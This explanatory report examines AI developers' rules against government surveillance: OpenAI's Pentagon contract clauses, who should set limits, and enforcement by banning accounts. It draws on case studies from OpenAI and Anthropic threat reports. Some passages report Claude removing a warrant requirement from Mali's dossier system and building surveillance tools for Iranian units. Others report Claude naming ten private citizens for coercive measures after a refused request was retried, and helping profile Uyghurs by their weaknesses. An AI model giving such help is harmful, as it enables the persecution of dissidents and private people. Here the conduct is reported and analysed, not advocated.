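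The contract is much less clear about messages collected incidentally. When the parties signed, section 702 of FISA allowed the government to collect the communications of foreigners abroad from US companies without individual warrants. The government could not target Americans this way, but it could collect and keep their messages with foreign targets. NSA analysts could then search the collection for an American's name if they reasonably expected to find foreign intelligence. In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, a federal judge in New York held that similar searches by the FBI generally required a warrant, in a ruling made public in 2025.

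On a natural reading, the amendment adds protection for Americans whose messages are collected incidentally. If an analyst asks the model to summarise everything one American wrote to a foreign target, the request is deliberate, and the amendment restricts how the Pentagon uses the system regardless of where the data came from. The Pentagon could answer that this is foreign intelligence work and not "domestic surveillance", a term the published clauses do not define. Excluding the NSA would protect Americans more reliably because the agency holds much of this material, but OpenAI has only described that exclusion and has not published the clause.

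Public posts have the least legal protection. The Fourth Amendment generally does not cover what people publish to everyone, and Pentagon rules let its intelligence units collect publicly available information about Americans for an authorised mission. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts the records federal agencies can keep on how people exercise their free speech rights, with exceptions that include authorised law enforcement activity. The February clause on "private information" barely applied to public posts. The March language is broader because "monitoring" of US persons is not limited to private material. It should stop the Pentagon from using the model to follow a list of named activists, but it probably does not stop a daily summary of public opinion about a troop deployment. The contract sets no threshold at which general analysis becomes monitoring of a person, so it is unclear whether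 the Pentagon could use a system that reads millions of posts and flags the most hostile authors for an analyst.

### Who should set the limit

OpenAI defends its approach first on grounds of democratic authority. Its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, released in July 2026, argued that accountable institutions, not "a small group of private actors", should decide how governments use AI. Companies have no mandate from voters, and they may set inconsistent limits or drop them when a contract is large enough. Congress had also considered some of the hard cases. In April 2024 the House rejected, on a tied vote of 212 to 212, a proposal to require warrants for searches of section 702 data for Americans' communications. A vendor that forbids such searches imposes a rule that elected representatives had declined to adopt.

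OpenAI does not fully follow this argument, since it keeps some limits of its own. The principles rule out mass domestic surveillance, which they define to include "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring", the use of inferred sensitive traits to disadvantage identifiable people, and retaliation for the lawful exercise of rights. They protect anyone within a government's jurisdiction, so they cover the student in Chicago. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) applied them to OpenAI's existing Pentagon work. But the definition again uses the word "unauthorized", so a programme could cover the whole population and fall outside that part of the definition if a statute authorised and constrained it.

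The case for a developer's limit is that AI has made surveillance easier since legislators wrote the law. Amodei argued during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon that AI can assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, at enormous scale. Much of the old protection came from the time surveillance took. An analyst who spends ten seconds on each post needs about 2,800 hours, well over a working year, to read a million of them, so agencies had to choose whom to watch. A model removes most of that work without any change in the law. Even OpenAI accepts in its principles that AI may create risks that existing legal and oversight frameworks do not fully anticipate. TechRadar reported that Noam Brown, the OpenAI researcher Mulligan had spoken to, acknowledged that the first contract left questions about new forms of "legal surveillance".

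This seems a good reason for a developer to refuse some lawful work while the law catches up, but a weaker reason to leave the decision with developers permanently. TechRadar also reported that Brown himself thought people's safety should not depend on faith in AI companies or spy agencies. Civil liberties groups take a similar view, and the way procurement works supports it. A contract binds the parties that signed it, and they can amend it in days, as OpenAI and the Pentagon did. The people under surveillance usually cannot read it or sue to enforce it, and the next supplier may accept different terms. A statute could bind every agency, whichever model it buys, and give courts a rule to apply.

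Part of OpenAI's answer is to strengthen public oversight. In August 2026, OpenAI argued that small teams using paper-era methods cannot review systems running at machine speed, and said its principles prioritize helping oversight bodies build the capacity to do so. Better tools would help inspectors find violations of existing rules, but inspectors cannot add a prohibition that the rules lack. In its July statement, OpenAI also supported "legislative efforts" on domestic surveillance, without naming a bill.

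One possible statutory answer to the location-data problem was the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have barred law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying certain personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The House passed it in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The Pentagon's AI strategy memo of January 2026 then called for "any lawful use" terms in contracts and for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", as quoted by longform.social. Under the memo, which surveillance is permissible depends on existing law, including where Congress and the Supreme Court have not supplied a clear rule.

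## Enforcement by banning accounts

The Pentagon could negotiate its terms, but most people who use ChatGPT or Claude accept the public usage policy as it stands. If a user breaks the surveillance rule, the developer's main remedy is to ban the account. OpenAI and Anthropic have published cases in which they banned people who appeared to work for police and intelligence services, most of them Chinese or Iranian. The developers chose which cases to publish, and outsiders can confirm only parts of them, but these cases are the best evidence of what enforcement achieves.

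### From detection to publication

According to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), Anthropic finds breaches through automated detection and user reports. Surveillance is hard to spot from a single request. Someone who asks for a translation of a poster for a Uyghur rights march may be planning to join the march or to police it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a meaningful share of the threats the company sees in this "gray zone" of translation, coding and other ordinary work. OpenAI's investigators therefore look for patterns in an account's activity over time.

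They then try to establish who is behind the account, using evidence such as language, working hours, official jargon and whatever users reveal about themselves. One person who used Claude to compile files on religious leaders disclosed that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state, according to Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*. Anthropic attaches a confidence level to some of its conclusions. It had high confidence that two Iranian units belonged to domestic security bodies, but only low confidence that an operator spying on Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor rather than a state officer.

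Neither company needs to settle that question before banning an account, because a breach of its rules is sufficient grounds. OpenAI does not offer its models in China, so a police officer in China breaks its access rules by logging in.

Anthropic's policy allows it to warn users, slow down or limit their access, suspend them or ban them. Anthropic banned the accounts in all the surveillance cases it published in September 2026. It also adjusted its detection systems and, at its discretion, shared technical details with other companies and the authorities when the activity reached beyond its platform.

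Developers publish some cases as the last step in enforcement. OpenAI began its public threat reports in February 2024 and had described more than 40 networks by October 2025. Anthropic publishes the most notable and novel cases, so its reports do not show what typical misuse looks like.

### What the ban totals count

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025 (Anthropic, 2026), about twice the 690,000 it reported for the previous half-year (Anthropic, 2025). The number rose to 11.4 million between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

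Anthropic does not count surveillance separately in these totals. They combine breaches of the usage policy, the terms of service and the rules on which countries may have access, so readers cannot tell from the eightfold jump in 2026 whether more people were using Claude to spy. Anthropic does report child safety separately. It has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). For surveillance, readers have to rely on numbers from individual cases, such as the 16 accounts that Anthropic took from the two Iranian units.

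### The protest-monitoring tool of February 2025

The tool for reporting on Western protests, which OpenAI treated as unauthorised monitoring, is a good case for testing what a ban can do. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a group of users who wrote in Chinese, during mainland business hours, and at a pace that suggested they were typing by hand. They used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant, which was meant to read posts on X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms and pick out calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China. They also had ChatGPT proofread claims that the findings had been sent to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom.

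One account used ChatGPT to debug and modify the product's code. That work alerted OpenAI, according to Nover's *OpenAI digs up a Chinese surveillance tool*. OpenAI's description of the case mentions no refusals.

OpenAI stated that other companies' models powered the tool. It based this on the code, which most often named Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, as the model for the tool's analysis. The code called the model through Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computers. OpenAI's statement is a sound reading of the code, and it saw no sign of the tool running on OpenAI's models. But OpenAI did not observe the tool in operation and could not tell whether anyone had used it.

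If the tool did run on Llama, the ban deprived its makers only of ChatGPT's help with copywriting and debugging. OpenAI could not switch off the tool itself, and neither could Meta, whose licence gives it at most a legal claim against someone running a downloaded copy. A team with a finished tool could have carried on without ChatGPT, but one still struggling with bugs would have needed another model or more programmers. OpenAI could not tell which situation applied, and acknowledged that assessing the ban's impact would require information from others, including operators of open-source models.

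### OpenAI's later cases

Two of the users OpenAI banned in October 2025 had asked ChatGPT for help writing documents about surveillance systems. One wanted project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client, that would scan X, TikTok, Reddit and other platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. The other, who OpenAI thought was probably connected to a government body, wanted a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model" that would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by people classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk. Neither user asked ChatGPT to do any monitoring, and OpenAI could not confirm that a Chinese government body had used either system.

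Other users in the same group tried to investigate critics directly. One asked ChatGPT who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not include the answers.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became prime minister of Japan. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help.

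The user revealed much of this by using ChatGPT to edit periodic reports on "cyber special operations" against dissidents. The reports mentioned 300 operators in one province, thousands of fake accounts, and experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI, which banned the account, could not verify all of the claims but found online traces matching some of them, including a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian.

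OpenAI's most recent case involving surveillance dates from June 2026. Users whose vocabulary suggested a link to China's public security system asked ChatGPT for a concept for a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", analyse them and send out risk alerts. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) reported that ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting the data. OpenAI could not identify the users' institution.

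The same month's report, *OpenAI's PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US (2026)*, describes a second group that probably worked for a private technology company with provincial government clients. The group asked ChatGPT for public information about Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li, and for comments insulting him. ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks. OpenAI banned both groups. Its August and October 2026 reports cover influence operations linked to Russia and Iran.

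### Anthropic's surveillance cases of 2026

The users in Anthropic's September report got much more help from Claude. In Mali, one subscriber, probably a consultant to the state intelligence service, used it to build a platform called Lakana 360. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can also produce an intelligence dossier on any phone number. At the subscriber's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part of the system that writes the dossiers. Anthropic reported no refusals in this case and did not say how it found the account. It banned the subscriber, but the intelligence service was already running the platform on its own computers with other models.

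Claude resisted the two Iranian units more, refusing explicit requests to profile people, but it complied with many requests for surveillance software. One unit built a Firefox extension that harvested the identities of social media users. The other used Claude to build a new front end for a government case-management system that stores people's beliefs and criminal records. It also used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets, from which it picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.

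In China, a police academy student asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first, but when the student tried again, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring. A municipal cyber police unit used Claude to query a government surveillance database and write daily reports. A local state security bureau asked for the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Anthropic admitted that in one of these operations Claude had complied across many sessions without any intervention.

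The operator targeting Uyghurs in Syria spoke no Arabic. Claude drafted recruitment messages in Syrian dialect, translated replies as they arrived, and helped profile people by weaknesses such as debt or separation from their families. It declined requests about covert interrogation and creating fake personas on a large scale.

In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it tied to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor. The account had been used to give Claude batches of about 25 social media posts and ask for each author's location, demographic group and political leaning. The vendor's platform was still being piloted, and Anthropic found no evidence that the vendor had used the platform's later stages, such as infiltrating private chat groups, against real people.

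### Whether banned users simply go elsewhere

The most serious criticism of bans is that they push users to other models, and Anthropic does not deny that this happens. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, acknowledged in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that some users had moved to open-source models after Anthropic's safeguards or enforcement created too much friction. Others already used more than one provider. In the cases OpenAI reported in October 2025, foreign adversaries typically planned with ChatGPT and carried out the plans with other models, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025).

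The alternatives are also good. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to calculate that the best open-weight model trailed the best public closed models by about three months. Bans probably offer less protection than even that small gap suggests, because surveillance rarely needs the strongest model. None of Anthropic's surveillance cases involved its more powerful Fable or Mythos models.

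Still, these users kept turning to American models, although several had capable Chinese ones at home. OpenAI could not say why, but their choice suggests the alternatives were worse or less convenient for some of the work. A ban therefore makes their work harder, most of all when the model supplies a skill the user lacks. Without the model, the operator in Syria would have needed an Arabic speaker. A Chinese religious affairs unit had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office that used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Without Claude, it would have had to adapt its work to another model or rehire analysts.

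Detecting misuse earlier would limit surveillance more than banning more accounts. A ban can stop a project while the model is still writing the software, as may have happened with S2T. In Mali, the ban came after the system was deployed, so the intelligence service lost further help with design but kept the system.

### Exposure and shared warnings

Publishing a case can also help people outside the developer. Ben Nimmo of OpenAI told reporters that the February 2026 case "revealed a lot about China's strategy" for covert influence and transnational repression, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). The user's reports described operators posing as US immigration officials to frighten a dissident and forging documents from a US county court to get an account taken down. Dissidents and social media companies that know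 of these tactics can recognise them more easily. If the user had worked only with a local model, OpenAI would never have seen the reports.

Companies have also used each other's findings. Anthropic discovered a Kenyan political influence operation after a tip from OpenAI, and OpenAI found that someone it had banned the year before was linked to an operation Anthropic had exposed. Both examples concern influence campaigns, but warnings about surveillance go through the same channels. Anthropic shared details of the S2T account with partners who track surveillance vendors.

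The benefit has limits. The Takaichi campaign achieved little mainly because few people saw its posts and the platforms removed almost 200 of its accounts within days, months before OpenAI published its findings.

### Users whom the developer cannot see

To detect forbidden uses, a developer needs access to what users type. Anthropic has no such access on Pentagon systems, so it would learn of a forbidden use only if the customer or a whistleblower disclosed it. OpenAI, which runs its models for the Pentagon in its own cloud, may see more. Where the developer can't monitor accounts, the contract needs to provide for audit rights or an independent inspector.

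This partly explains why none of the published surveillance cases described here concerns a US agency. They concern users in China, Iran and Mali, commercial vendors, and others who hid their purpose. US agencies can negotiate exceptions, and the contractors in the 2025 dispute apparently asked before they acted, so Anthropic could refuse their requests instead of banning accounts.

The difference is reasonably defensible because, unlike a covert user, a customer who discloses a plan and accepts a refusal has not broken the rule. The same September report also tied an influence operation that profiled members of the European Parliament to officials of the United Arab Emirates, a US partner, so Anthropic does not report only on US rivals. OpenAI is more open about its selection, since its October 2025 report presents the work as a way to stop authoritarian regimes from using AI to control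 their citizens. Neither company's reports show that democratic governments follow the rules. Unlike the complaint that Anthropic favours one US party over another, this concern does not depend on anyone's motives, because negotiated access and limited visibility would produce the same pattern even without bias.

### Mistakes and the monitoring of users

Outsiders cannot tell how many breaches the developers miss, because a threat report lists only what the company found. Anthropic's admission about the Chinese cases shows that Claude can assist a security bureau for many sessions before anyone intervenes. Independent evidence sometimes supports a reported case. The S2T platform closely resembled a product that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described in 2023 from a leaked brochure. But such evidence cannot reveal unreported cases.

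Mistaken bans are slightly easier to study. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11 per cent of the number appealed. In the previous half-year, it received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, about 3 per cent. The increase could mean Anthropic made more mistakes or reviewed appeals more generously. Neither percentage measures the error rate for all bans, because most banned users never appeal and Anthropic judges the appeals itself. An auditor with access to a random sample of accounts could estimate both the missed breaches and the mistaken bans.

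To enforce a rule against surveillance, a developer also has to monitor its own customers. OpenAI's investigators read a user's end-of-year performance review, and Anthropic recorded what one of its users had disclosed about their job. The same monitoring applies to journalists, lawyers and dissidents, and a researcher studying repression may upload the same protest posters as a police analyst. Looking at patterns over time should reduce false alarms, but it requires examining more of a person's conversations.

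Developers can reply that they announce the monitoring in their policies, that they use it to enforce terms the user has accepted, and that the usual penalty is losing an account, not being arrested. These points distinguish them from a state security bureau, though few people read the terms, and both companies may share what they find with others. The developers could partly address the remaining concerns by publishing how many conversations their staff read, how long they keep them, and how often they pass information to governments because of a suspected breach. Anthropic already publishes reports on government requests for user data, but those don't cover information that it volunteers.
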